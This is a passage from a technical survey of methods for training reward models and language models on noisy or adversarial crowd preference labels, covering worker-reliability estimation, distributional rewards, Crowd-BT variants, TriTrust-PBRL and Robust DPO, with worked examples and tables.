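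With the default λ of 1 and four equally reliable workers, a unanimous comparison has a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split 0.59 and a two-to-two split 0.50. By this formula, highly contested pairs count more than half as much as unanimous ones, although the paper describes their weight as minimal. The appendix mentions normalising the weights, which could widen the range.

The weight can also conflict with the label. If the 90% worker says A and two 60% workers say B, the Dawid–Skene estimate gives A an 80% probability. But P is 0.9 / 2.1, or 43%, so the weight treats the comparison as almost evenly split. P adds up the workers' reliabilities, while the label estimate uses their odds, which differ much more.

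The team used helpfulness judgements from MultiPref (10,461 comparisons by 227 workers) and HelpSteer2 (11,824 comparisons). The mean reliabilities given earlier were 0.646 and 0.617, whereas guessing among three answers would give 0.33. Some MultiPref workers scored below 0.4, mainly because they had answered too few questions for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699.

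The HelpSteer2 dataset has no worker identifiers, so Huang and colleagues used the position of each answer in the record instead, as if one person had given every first answer, another every second answer, and so on. The HelpSteer2 figures therefore do not describe individual people. The six positions differed in average score and in the size of the gaps between answers, which the team takes as evidence that the positions carry useful information. The differences could also come from how the dataset was assembled, for example if the later positions were filled only for some pairs.

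### What RGPO gained

Huang and colleagues trained two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three algorithms on both datasets, and tested each with and without RGPO. The two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, measure how often a model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 also reports this rate corrected for answer length.

RGPO raised 32 of the 36 scores. The other four, all for Qwen, fell by about one point or less. For Llama trained on MultiPref with DPO, the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, and ten of those came from one algorithm, SimPO. On HelpSteer2, SimPO had done badly without RGPO, which left a lot of room to improve. Even with RGPO, Qwen trained with SimPO on HelpSteer2 scored lower on every measure than it had before any training, and its Arena-Hard win rate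 fell from 74.4% to 64.9%.

The team then removed each part of the method in turn, for Llama trained on MultiPref with DPO:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with a simple vote | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Agreement weight only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimate only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both (full RGPO) | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

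Most of the gain comes from the reliability estimate. Adding the agreement weight improves results by about another point, but using that weight alone has little effect or makes results slightly worse.

It is less clear that the gain comes from knowing which workers to trust. On MultiPref, RGPO classed 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, and dropped them. It therefore trained on about 19% fewer pairs, which also explains the 19% reduction in training time that the paper reports. Removing the most contested pairs might have helped by itself. Huang and colleagues tested a simpler filter, which removed answers that workers had marked as unsure or guessed. It did less well than RGPO, but it removed only 4% of the answers. A fairer test would drop as many comparisons as RGPO does, choosing the ones with the closest votes.

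### Consistent minorities

Methods that score workers by how well they match an estimated true label can give a careful worker who belongs to a minority the same score as a careless one.

Suppose that all workers agree on 70% of the comparisons, and that the other 30% are matters of taste on which a minority consistently prefers the opposite of what the majority prefers. A minority worker then matches the estimated labels 70% of the time, the same rate as a worker who makes random mistakes on 30% of answers. The log-odds rule gives each minority vote a weight of 0.85, and it gives each majority vote a weight of 2.94 if majority workers match the labels 95% of the time. One majority worker can therefore outvote three minority workers on a question of taste, although nobody has made a mistake and the three would have won a simple majority vote.

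Huang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, saying that the estimated label statistically summarizes varied opinions and need not be the single correct answer. However, training still pushes the model towards that one label. In their examples, workers agree most on questions with checkable facts and least on creative writing and personal advice. Dropping or down-weighting contested comparisons therefore reduces feedback mostly where tastes differ. Losing some of that feedback may not matter, since some answers reflect no stable preference, but the votes alone don't show which.

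Designers can often tell a minority from a group of careless workers by checking whether the low-scoring workers agree with one another. People who share a goal depart from the majority on the same comparisons, while two careless workers rarely make the same mistakes because their mistakes are random. This check requires worker identifiers and many comparisons judged by the same people. It can't show whether the group has a legitimate preference, has misread the instructions or is colluding.

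### Keeping a spread of scores

An alternative is to stop reducing each behaviour to one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, start from *hidden context*, their term for anything that affects a worker's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the worker is, which instructions they followed and how tired they were.

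When workers compare every pair equally often, standard training ranks options by the share of votes each one wins, as in the previous section. The researchers show that this amounts to a voting rule called the *Borda count*, which does not account for how strongly people feel. In their example, a company uses customer feedback to train a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave it out, which slightly helps most users but seriously hurts the students who need the money.

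Some invented numbers show why a better algorithm cannot fix this using the same votes:

| | Value to the 80% with high incomes | Value to the 20% with low incomes | Average value | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large benefit | −1 | +20 | +3.2 | 80% against |
| Small benefit | −1 | +2 | −0.4 | 80% against |

Mentioning the grant is better on average in the first case and worse in the second, but the votes are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that turns comparisons into a single score for each option can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited data. The Borda count also gives workers a reason to misreport their preferences, because doing so can move the result towards what they want.

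Their method, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The loss when a worker prefers A to B is

−ln Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Answers that win some comparisons and lose others for no reason visible in the text tend to get a large σ. A second version predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels. Neither version needs worker identifiers or repeated answers.

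The spread of scores can reveal that a dataset mixes different standards. In HH-RLHF, workers judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. r² is the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain. With the first version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

Designers can also use the spread to choose more cautiously, by ranking answers by a score near the bottom of each answer's range. If answer A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, there is a 1% chance that its score is below −2.7. If answer B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, there is a 1% chance that its score is below −0.2. A cautious designer would pick B, although A has the higher mean.

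Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They trained each reward model on both halves of the data, then measured how often it scored the harmful answer above a safe one and how often it matched workers' judgements of which answer was more helpful.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Matches workers on helpfulness |
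|---|---|---|
| Standard, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, ranked cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed score levels, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed score levels, ranked cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The most cautious model nearly halved the rate of harmful choices. Both cautious models were about two points less accurate than the standard one on ordinary prompts, despite the paper's claim that caution does not reduce accuracy there. Keeping a spread but not ranking cautiously made harmful choices more common. The test covered only reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on them would behave.

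Another drawback of caution is that it lowers the score of anything contested. It guards against answers that some people strongly reject, but doesn't help people who strongly want something that others mildly dislike. Information about the Pell Grant would have a wide range of scores, so a cautious ranking would make the chatbot even less likely to mention it. In that case, a better use of the spread is Siththaranjan and colleagues' first recommendation, that designers read the answers with the widest ranges and decide what to do about them.

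A wide spread also doesn't show whether people disagree with one another or each answer inconsistently. Chhan and colleagues add that methods of this kind may need restrictive assumptions about the shape of the range, and large amounts of data. Their own method needs less data to separate groups, but it requires identifiers and complete answers.

### More answers or more comparisons

Money spent on a repeated answer could have paid for a judgement of a new pair. The table gives a rough idea of this trade-off for a budget of 15,000 answers. It uses the cost formula from the previous section, in which a label that is right with probability p is worth about (2p − 1)² of a clean one, and assumes that errors are independent and that every pair has a true label.

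| Each worker's accuracy | One answer on 15,000 pairs | Majority of 3 on 5,000 pairs | Majority of 15 on 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 clean labels | 440 | 330 |
| 70% | 2,400 | 1,600 | 810 |
| 80% | 5,400 | 3,100 | 980 |

New comparisons are the better use of the money in every row. A majority vote of three workers who are each 70% accurate is right more often than a single worker, but not by enough to make up for covering a third as many pairs. The reward model already averages out independent mistakes across similar comparisons, so correcting each one gains little. The advantage of new pairs is smaller when workers are less accurate, and it disappears if there are no useful new pairs to judge. This conclusion comes from arithmetic, since neither Chhan and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues compared the two options at equal cost.

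Repeated answers are more useful when they help designers identify bad workers. Suppose that a third of the crowd clicks at random and the rest are 85% accurate. If every answer goes into training, 15,000 answers are worth about 3,300 clean labels. If designers could remove the random clickers, the remaining 10,000 answers would be worth 4,900. Designers could therefore spend up to a third of the budget on repeats and do no worse than if they had trained on every answer. A few hundred shared comparisons may be enough to identify the random clickers. Hidden test questions can also identify them where clear answers exist, and some methods estimate reliability without any repeats.

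Collecting several answers to each question is also useful for test data, because even a perfect reward model matches workers' labels only as often as those labels are right. If each worker is 84% accurate, using the majority answer of three workers raises a perfect model's measured accuracy from 84% to 93%.

Designers can collect more answers for some comparisons than for others. Ibrahim and colleagues describe *active learning* methods that request another answer where the current label is least certain and send the question to a worker who is likely to answer correctly. They report that these methods do better than choosing items and workers at random, but advise keeping some assignments random because early estimates of reliability are unreliable. With preferences, the least certain labels may often be matters of taste, so collecting more votes on them could spend much of the budget on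 questions that votes can't settle.

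## Learning how far to trust each worker

The Dawid–Skene and spectral methods find reliable workers by comparing different people's answers to the same questions. Most projects pay for only one answer per comparison, so their workers rarely answer the same questions. A reward model makes it possible to compare workers who never judged the same pair, because it predicts each comparison from everyone's answers to similar ones. If a worker usually picks the clip that the model scores higher, the program gives that worker's answers more weight in training the model. This method requires worker identifiers, and it can learn a reward that is exactly backwards.

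### Two ways to model a worker

Chen and colleagues published the Crowd-BT model in 2013. It adds to the Bradley–Terry model a probability q for each worker. With probability q, the worker reports the preference that the Bradley–Terry model generates, and otherwise reports the reverse:

P(worker picks A) = q σ(R(A) − R(B)) + (1 − q) σ(R(B) − R(A)).

A worker with q = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with q = ½ answers at random, and one with q = 0 always reports the reverse. This is the earlier formula for random reversals, with a separate flip rate, 1 − q, for each worker.

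The signed model uses a multiplier instead:

P(worker picks A) = σ(α(R(A) − R(B))).

Here α is the rationality coefficient from the Bradley–Terry formula, estimated separately for each worker. It is positive for a reliable worker, near zero for one who answers at random, and negative for one who tends to choose the worse option.

The two models can describe similar behaviour on close pairs but differ on easy ones. The table shows how often each kind of worker picks the better clip.

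| Score gap | Crowd-BT worker, q = 0.8 | Signed worker, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 62% |
| 4 | 79% | 88% |
| 8 | 80% | 98% |

The Crowd-BT worker is like someone who presses the wrong button a fifth of the time, even on the easiest pair, while the signed worker is like someone who reads everything but is poor at spotting small differences. A few easy test questions would show which description fits a real crowd better.

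Either number is easy to estimate once the scores are known. Suppose a worker judges 100 pairs, each with a score gap of 1, and picks the higher-scored item 62 times. Then α is ln(62/38), or 0.49, and q is (0.62 − 0.27)/(0.73 − 0.27), or 0.76.

In practice the scores are unknown too, so programs estimate both together. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, do this for the signed model, with α between −1 and 1. Let d be the chosen item's score minus the rejected item's. The program updates each worker's trust to

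α = Σ d / (2 Σ k d²), where k = tanh(αd/2)/(2αd),

using the previous α to calculate k, which is ¼ when α is zero. If a worker judges ten pairs with a gap of 1 and picks the higher-scored item in seven, Σ d is 4 and Σ d² is 10. Starting from zero, α becomes 0.80, then 0.84, and settles at 0.85. The program then recalculates the items' scores with the new trusts and repeats both steps.

The benefit depends on how many bad workers remain. On FaceAge, a dataset in which 4,091 workers judged which of two people looked older, the signed method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly by true age, compared with 79.17% for Crowd-BT and 79.01% for the plain Bradley–Terry model. The differences were small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, the signed method scored 69.6%, Crowd-BT 70.0% and the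 plain model 68.0%.

Shejole and colleagues then added simulated spammers to FaceAge, some answering at random, some always choosing the same side and some reversing their answers. The signed methods held up best, while the plain model's ranking became much worse. However, spammers never made up more than 44.4% of the crowd, so the experiment does not show what happens when they are the majority.

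These methods also need enough answers from each person. In simulations with 25,000 comparisons, every method did worse as the crowd grew from 500 workers to 8,000, which reduced each worker's share from 50 answers to about three. According to Shejole and colleagues, Crowd-BT also needs questions with known answers to set each worker's starting q. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) explains that Crowd-BT handles sparse data by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, as judged by an imaginary perfect worker. This keeps a few votes from pushing the real scores far apart.

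The order of workers' trust values can be more accurate than the values themselves. *REALM* (2026) learns an expertise value for each annotator while training a language model, and it ranked the annotators correctly in all 15 of its tests. On tasks with several options, it estimated a reliable annotator's expertise at between 0.81 and 0.99, when the true value was 0.9. The estimate was only 0.28 on PIQA, which has two options, as preference comparisons usually do.

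### Scoring behaviour that nobody has judged

Crowd-BT and Shejole and colleagues' method score a fixed list of items, but an agent keeps producing new behaviour. Several projects therefore combine worker reliability estimates with a reward model.

Zhang and Kashima's Deep Crowd-BT (2022) learns a reward network from recorded behaviour. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method estimates the reliability of each comparison from the worker's identity, other workers' answers to the same comparison and the reward model's current prediction. It can therefore rate the same worker as reliable on one comparison and unreliable on another, but it relies on several workers answering the same comparison.

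Czempin and colleagues (2025) use a multiplier like α that can vary with the situation, so a worker can be an expert on some questions and a novice on others. Their main setting assumes that nobody answers in reverse, and they do not allow a negative multiplier. They also need a trusted set of answers to decide which saved version of the model to keep.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply the Crowd-BT formula to language models. Let p be the probability that the language model being trained currently gives to the recorded choice. The chance that the recorded label is correct is then

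w = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Training counts the label as w of a vote for the recorded choice and 1 − w of a vote for the other answer. The worker's new q is the average w of all their labels. In practice, the program updates q gradually after each small batch.

For a worker with q = 0.9, w is 0.9 when the model favors neither answer (p = 0.5), 0.69 when p is 0.2 and 0.32 when p is 0.05. Once p falls below 1 − q, the program treats the label as probably wrong and learns mostly from the opposite label. The language model therefore helps to correct its own training data. Cao and colleagues prove that the method finds each worker's true reliability if the model's probabilities are already right, but acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust wrong labels. A mistake that the model shares with most workers could have the same effect.

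RE-PO achieved its best-known gains without distinguishing between workers. Its main datasets have no worker identifiers, so the team treated all the labels as one person's. With DPO, RE-PO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of Mistral-7B, an open language model, from 28.5% to 35.5%. The gain depended on the starting value of q. The team used 0.9, whereas values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave scores of about 31%.

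MultiPref does include worker identifiers, and estimating a separate q for each worker raised Mistral's score from 28.8% to 31.8% and Llama-3-8B's from 36.7% to 41.1%. The team didn't try estimating a single q for all workers, so it is unclear how much the identifiers helped.

The table compares these methods with TriTrust-PBRL, the method that Hosseini and colleagues propose.

| Method | What it assumes about workers | What else it needs |
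|---|---|---|
| Crowd-BT | Each has a fixed chance of reporting the reverse | A fixed list of items; known answers for the starting estimates |
| Deep Crowd-BT | Reliability varies between comparisons | Recorded behaviour; some repeated answers |
| Czempin and colleagues | Nobody answers in reverse; skill may vary by situation | Answers collected in advance; a trusted subset |
| RE-PO | Each has a fixed chance of being right | A starting model whose judgements are mostly sound |
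| TriTrust-PBRL | Each has a fixed trust, which may be negative | More reliable workers than reversed ones |

### How TriTrust-PBRL updates trust

TriTrust-PBRL learns a positive or negative trust score for each worker while the agent is still training. It extends PEBBLE, an algorithm that learns from comparisons of clips and gives every worker the same weight. Workers can judge entirely different clips.

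Write ΔR for the reward model's score for clip A minus its score for clip B, and let y be 1 if the worker chose A and 0 otherwise. The slope of the loss with respect to the worker's trust is

Σ [σ(α ΔR) − y] ΔR,

and training moves α in the opposite direction. Suppose that α is zero and A leads by 2. The predicted chance of a vote for A is 50%, so a vote for A gives a slope of −1 and raises α, while a vote for B gives +1 and lowers it. If the worker picks the higher-scored clip in 80% of such pairs, α rises until σ(2α) is 80%, at about 0.69. A worker who picks the lower-scored clip 80% of the time ends at −0.69, and the reward model then learns from the reverse of that worker's votes. Random votes cancel out at zero. If chance moves a random worker's α away from zero, the average update moves it back.

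This calculation treats the reward as fixed, but the reward changes at the same time, which creates three practical problems.

As with β, comparisons alone do not determine the scale of trust. TriTrust-PBRL therefore replaces each α with

tanh(α) / (the largest |tanh(α)| among the workers).

If four workers have α values of 1.5, 1.5, 0.1 and −1.5, their normalised trusts are 1, 1, 0.11 and −1. Every α starts at 0.01, so every normalised trust starts at 1 and the first update treats all workers equally.

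A worker who answers at random can still distort the reward before their trust has fallen. To reduce this, the program multiplies each worker's part of the reward loss by |tanh(α)| divided by the workers' average |tanh(α)|. In the example, the weights are 1.29 for the three consistent workers and 0.14 for the random one. Trust already scales each vote's effect on the reward, so the two factors together cut the random worker's influence to roughly one-eightieth of a consistent worker's. The reversed worker keeps full influence, and the program corrects the direction of their votes.

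These weights also depend on α, so with a single loss the program could lower that loss by reducing the weight of people whose answers are hard to predict. Hosseini and colleagues prevent this by using two losses. At every training step, they update the scores using a reward loss that includes the weights, with trust held fixed. They also update trust using a trust loss that omits the weights, with the scores held fixed.

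To test these choices, the team trained a simulated two-legged robot with two reliable workers, two who answered at random and one who always gave the opposite answer. The full method reached a reward of about 950. Without the extra weights, it levelled off at about 550. A version that used Crowd-BT's q instead of signed trust reached about 850, then became unstable and fell to about 700. Both models can describe these simulated workers perfectly (q would be 1, ½ and 0), so the signed version probably did better because it was easier to train. The comparison covers only one task and one mix of workers.

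### A reward that is exactly backwards

Reversing the sign of every score and every worker's trust leaves all predictions unchanged. Suppose clip A scores 2 points higher than clip B, a reliable worker has a trust of 1 and an adversary has a trust of −1. The model predicts that the reliable worker picks A 88% of the time and the adversary 12%. If A instead scores 2 points lower and the two trusts swap signs, the predictions are the same. Collecting more answers therefore cannot show which version is right, but an agent trained on the wrong one will seek out the worst behaviour. Crowd-BT has the same ambiguity, because reversing the sign of every score and replacing each q with 1 − q also leaves its predictions unchanged.

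TriTrust-PBRL relies on its starting point to choose between the two. It starts with zero reward everywhere and equal trust in all workers, so the larger side determines the direction of the first update. Workers who agree with that direction then gain trust, which reinforces it.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this without an agent. Four simulated workers each judged 256 pairs of clips that no other worker saw. They ran each setting 200 times and counted a run as correct if the correlation between the learned and true rewards was above 0.5. The columns show the typical score gap between clips before training. The columns for 0 and 1.4 come from the main experiment, and those for 0.5 and 6 come from a separate set of runs.

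| Workers | 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 100% | 18% | 0% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversary | 100% | 98.5% | 36% | 16% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversaries | 0% | 5% | 62.5% | 81.5% |

With a starting reward of zero, the larger side always won. Small starting gaps changed little, which is reassuring because an ordinary neural network starts with a gap of roughly 0.25 to 0.5 in this setting. Large gaps broke the method, producing mostly wrong results when reliable workers had the majority and mostly right ones when adversaries did. Hosseini and colleagues explain that a large random reward points in an arbitrary direction before anyone has voted, and training then locks that direction in. But in that case the rates should be similar in all three rows, and they aren't, so something must have pushed training against the majority.

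With ten workers and a starting reward of zero, the team tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and reversed workers. About 99% of runs were correct when reliable workers outnumbered reversed ones. Results were close to chance when the two groups were equal, and the reward was backwards when reversed workers outnumbered reliable ones. Random workers had little effect, although having many of them made the outcome less certain when the other two groups were nearly equal. Reliable workers therefore do not need to be a majority of the crowd.

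Milder adversaries caused no problems as long as three of the four workers were reliable. A worker who reversed their answers weakly but consistently got a weaker negative trust. One who reversed about half of their answers got a trust near zero, which is appropriate because those answers contain no usable signal.

### Whether reliable workers will outnumber the others

The assumption is safe for large crowds whose members make unrelated mistakes. Suppose a tenth of workers have misread which button means "better" and everyone else is reliable. A random group of four includes at least two such workers about 5% of the time, enough to tie or outvote the others. In a group of 15, the chance that such workers form a majority is about 1 in 30,000.

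A larger crowd doesn't help if the workers share a cause of error. Confusing instructions, for example, could reverse most people's answers. Workers can also consistently choose the worse answer on only one kind of item. Suppose that in a set of comparisons the longer answer is always less accurate, and that seven out of ten workers choose it while the other three choose the accurate one. The reward model learns to favour length, and the three careful workers get negative trust. The program then reverses their votes, so they count as evidence for the longer answer, whereas a simple vote would at least count them for the accurate one.

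The simulated workers in these tests all gave the same number of answers, so it's unclear whether reliable workers need to outnumber adversaries or just give more answers than them. If the program samples answers at random from the whole dataset, one adversary with 500 answers may outweigh three reliable workers with 100 each. Sampling equally from each worker would prevent this.

Another difficulty arises when workers never judge the same clips. If each clip had its own independent score, the program could reverse one worker's trust and the scores of that worker's clips without changing any prediction. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, with enough shared comparisons, predictions stay the same only if every worker's trust and every score are reversed together. But their experiments have no shared comparisons and instead rely on the reward network to link the workers by giving similar clips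 similar scores. The researchers acknowledge that their proof does not cover this.

A few comparisons with known answers can show whether the reward has the right sign, since the only possibilities are the correct reward and its reverse. If the correct reward gets each comparison right with probability 80%, independently of the others, it gets most of 15 right 99.6% of the time. Designers can then reverse a reward that gets most of them wrong. This would not correct a reward that gets the known comparisons right but is wrong about something else, such as length. Hosseini and colleagues leave such outside evidence to future work.

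Designers who suspect a bias can include it in the model. Bugakova and colleagues' FactorBT assumes that each worker sometimes judges by the items' scores and sometimes by an irrelevant feature named by the designers, such as which side of the screen an item is on. In principle, answer length could be one of these features, but designers would have to decide that it is irrelevant, and longer answers are sometimes better.

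### Four control tasks

Hosseini and colleagues also trained agents with TriTrust-PBRL, still using simulated workers. In three tasks, four workers judged separate sets of clips, and the fourth gave either reversed or random answers. The team compared the results with those of PEBBLE, RIME, MCP and an agent trained on the true reward. RIME and MCP handle suspect answers without considering who gave them. Each result is an average of ten runs.

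| Task | One reversed worker | One random worker |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep-Into (a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole) | TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time and RIME about half as often; PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero | All methods learned; TriTrust-PBRL finished closest to the agent with the true reward |
| Door-Open (a robot arm opens a door) | TriTrust-PBRL kept a high success rate; PEBBLE's fell sharply | TriTrust-PBRL performed well |
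| Cheetah-Run (a simulated animal runs) | TriTrust-PBRL earned about 800; the best alternative, RIME, earned at most 570 | TriTrust-PBRL matched the agent with the true reward, with a smaller lead over the others |

TriTrust-PBRL's large advantage with a reversed worker is partly due to an uneven comparison. It uses information about which answers came from the same person, and RIME and MCP do not. Hosseini and colleagues also point out that neither of those methods was designed for a worker who always answers in reverse. The smaller lead with a random worker is a better guide to TriTrust-PBRL's advantage when workers are merely careless.

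The fourth task, Walker-Walk, used five workers and between 500 and 5,000 comparisons, and did not include PEBBLE, RIME or MCP. The team found that an adversary can be more useful than a random worker. With 500 comparisons, agents scored 533 when trained on feedback from two reliable workers, two random ones and one adversary, but 263 when a third random worker replaced the adversary. The adversary helped in three of the four such cases, and by an average of 98 across all four, but the difference had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

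Each simulated worker in these tasks was reliable, random or reversed the whole time. Real people get tired, know some subjects better than others and misread only some items. A single trust value averages over these differences. Someone who gives correct answers about robots and reversed answers about chatbots could get a trust value near zero, although either set of answers would be useful on its own.

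### Choosing whom to ask

Trust estimates can also help designers decide who should judge the next comparison. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) choose the worker whose answer is expected to improve the learned reward most. They found that this was often one of the less rational workers.

The signed model shows how this can happen. A very accurate worker nearly always picks the better clip, whether it is slightly better or far better, so the answers reveal the order but not the size of the gap. A less accurate worker makes more mistakes on close pairs, so the frequency of mistakes helps indicate the size of the gap. The table shows how much one answer reveals if the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, measured in *bits*, where one bit is enough to settle which possibility is true.

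| What the designers don't know | Worker with α = 1 | Worker with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether A leads by 1 or trails by 1 | 0.16 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Whether A leads by 1 or by 4 | 0.11 bits | Less than 0.001 bits |

The accurate worker is much better for learning which clip is better, but provides almost no information about how much better it is. The size of that gap matters when an agent has to make trade-offs, such as speed against the risk of falling. The less accurate worker's mistakes help measure the gap only if they become rarer as it grows. Mistakes from inattention are equally likely on every pair, so they provide no information about the gap. Hosseini and colleagues note that Barnett and colleagues also assume the designers already know how rational each worker is.

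In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) consider both when an agent should ask for feedback and whom it should ask. Asking improves the agent's knowledge of the reward, but the agent also has to act on what it has learned. They applied their method to recommending research papers and testing COVID-19 vaccines, and report that it did better than the alternatives they tried.

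The best choice of worker also depends on the question. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let a worker's rationality vary from one comparison to another and choose the worker and the comparison together. A program could then send code to programmers and medical advice to doctors. But Hosseini and colleagues note that the methods tested there were given each simulated worker's areas of expertise instead of having to discover them.

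A specialist's higher accuracy may not justify a higher price. By the earlier formula for the value of a label, an answer from a specialist who is right 95% of the time is worth 0.81 of a clean label, and an answer from a general worker who is right 70% of the time is worth 0.16. If their errors are independent, the specialist's answer is worth about five times as much. A specialist who charges 15 times as much is therefore poor value for ordinary comparisons, but may be the only person who can catch a mistake that general workers share.

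A program that always picks the workers it rates highest can drop good ones too early. Someone who is right 80% of the time gets at least three of their first five answers wrong about 6% of the time. If the program then stops giving that person tasks, it can't correct its estimate. *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* (2014) gives every task to two randomly chosen workers before using its estimates to select people. Its results suggest that estimating workers' expertise helps predict the right label more than estimating the tasks' difficulty does. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) describes a method from Welinder and colleagues that keeps using new workers alongside approved ones. The method collects labels for each image until it reaches a limit on confidence or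 cost, then approves the new workers whose labels seem good enough.

### Dividing the work between people and AI judges

A program can include an AI judge among the workers it chooses from. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), who created MultiPref, study how to learn which items to send to people and which to an AI judge.

Good routing could make labels more accurate than either an AI judge or people alone. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI judge is right on 90% of ordinary comparisons but only 45% of those that depend on a subtle error, which make up a fifth of the total. People are right 75% of the time on both kinds. The AI judge alone would get 81% right overall. Sending only the subtle comparisons to people would raise that to 87%, while paying for human answers on only a fifth of the data.

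A single trust value for the AI judge would hide this opportunity, because the judge is more accurate than people on average. Designers would have to estimate its accuracy separately for different kinds of items, which requires a sample with reliable answers. Disagreement between people and the AI judge can suggest where to look, but it can't show which of them is wrong.

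## Training on answers when nobody knows which are wrong

Many preference datasets contain only one label per comparison and no worker identifiers, so designers can't take a vote or estimate how far to trust each worker. They can still adjust the training loss to allow for an expected share of wrong labels, without identifying them. They can also look for labels that don't fit the rest of the data, then drop, reverse or down-weight them.

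### Label smoothing

Let L(chosen, rejected) be the ordinary loss for one comparison, −ln σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)). This loss keeps falling as the chosen answer's lead grows, so a reward model large enough to memorise single labels can become almost certain of all of them, including the wrong ones. *Label smoothing* prevents this by counting each label as 1 − ε of a vote for the chosen answer and ε of a vote for the rejected one:

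smoothed loss = (1 − ε)L(chosen, rejected) + εL(rejected, chosen).

With ε = 0.2, the two parts balance when the chosen answer scores ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, higher than the other. Training on that label then stops widening the gap.

Smoothing limits overconfidence but doesn't correct flipped labels. In the earlier example, 90% of choices truly favoured A. A 20% flip rate cut A's recorded share to 74% and its fitted lead from 2.2 to 1.05. Smoothing moves the share further towards one half, to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 64%, and reduces the fitted lead to 0.6. The random-answer term of 2017 avoids this second reduction because it adds the mistakes to the model's predictions instead of to the labels.

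### A loss that is right on average

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It scores each answer with κ ln(π/ρ), the penalty term from earlier, and adjusts the language model until the Bradley–Terry formula predicts the recorded choices well.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second part of the smoothed loss instead of adding it, and then rescale the result:

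corrected loss = [(1 − ε)L(chosen, rejected) − εL(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε).

The same formula works for training a reward model. If labels are flipped at random, the formula's average equals the loss on clean labels. To see why, we write L for the loss against the true label and L′ for the loss against the reversed label.

- With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is right, and the corrected loss is [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).
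- With probability ε the recorded label is reversed, and the corrected loss is [(1 − ε)L′ − εL] / (1 − 2ε).

Weighting each case by its probability and adding the results cancels the L′ terms and leaves [(1 − ε)² − ε²]L / (1 − 2ε). The average is L because (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model gives the better answer a 90% chance of winning, so L is 0.105 and L′ is 2.303. The corrected loss is then −0.627 for a correct label and 3.035 for a flipped one. The weighted average is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, which equals L.

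The corrected loss is right on average, but each label now has a larger and more erratic effect. In this example, the losses for a correct and a flipped label differ by 3.7. The difference grows to 11 at ε = 0.4 and 110 at ε = 0.49. At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. The correction removes the bias that flipped labels cause but doesn't recover the lost information, so training needs more labels. Chowdhury and colleagues find that their method, Robust DPO, needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs on clean data, the same factor as in the earlier formula.

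### Getting the flip rate wrong

Robust DPO also requires designers to know ε. If a share m of the recorded votes favours A, the corrected loss fits a preference of

(m − assumed rate) / (1 − 2 × assumed rate).

The table shows the fitted lead when the real flip rate is 20%.

| Assumed flip rate | True lead of 1 | True lead of 2.2 | True lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 0.57 | 1.05 | 1.32 |
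| 10% | 0.72 | 1.39 | 1.83 |
| 20% (correct) | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 3.9 | No limit |
| 30% | 1.71 | No limit | No limit |

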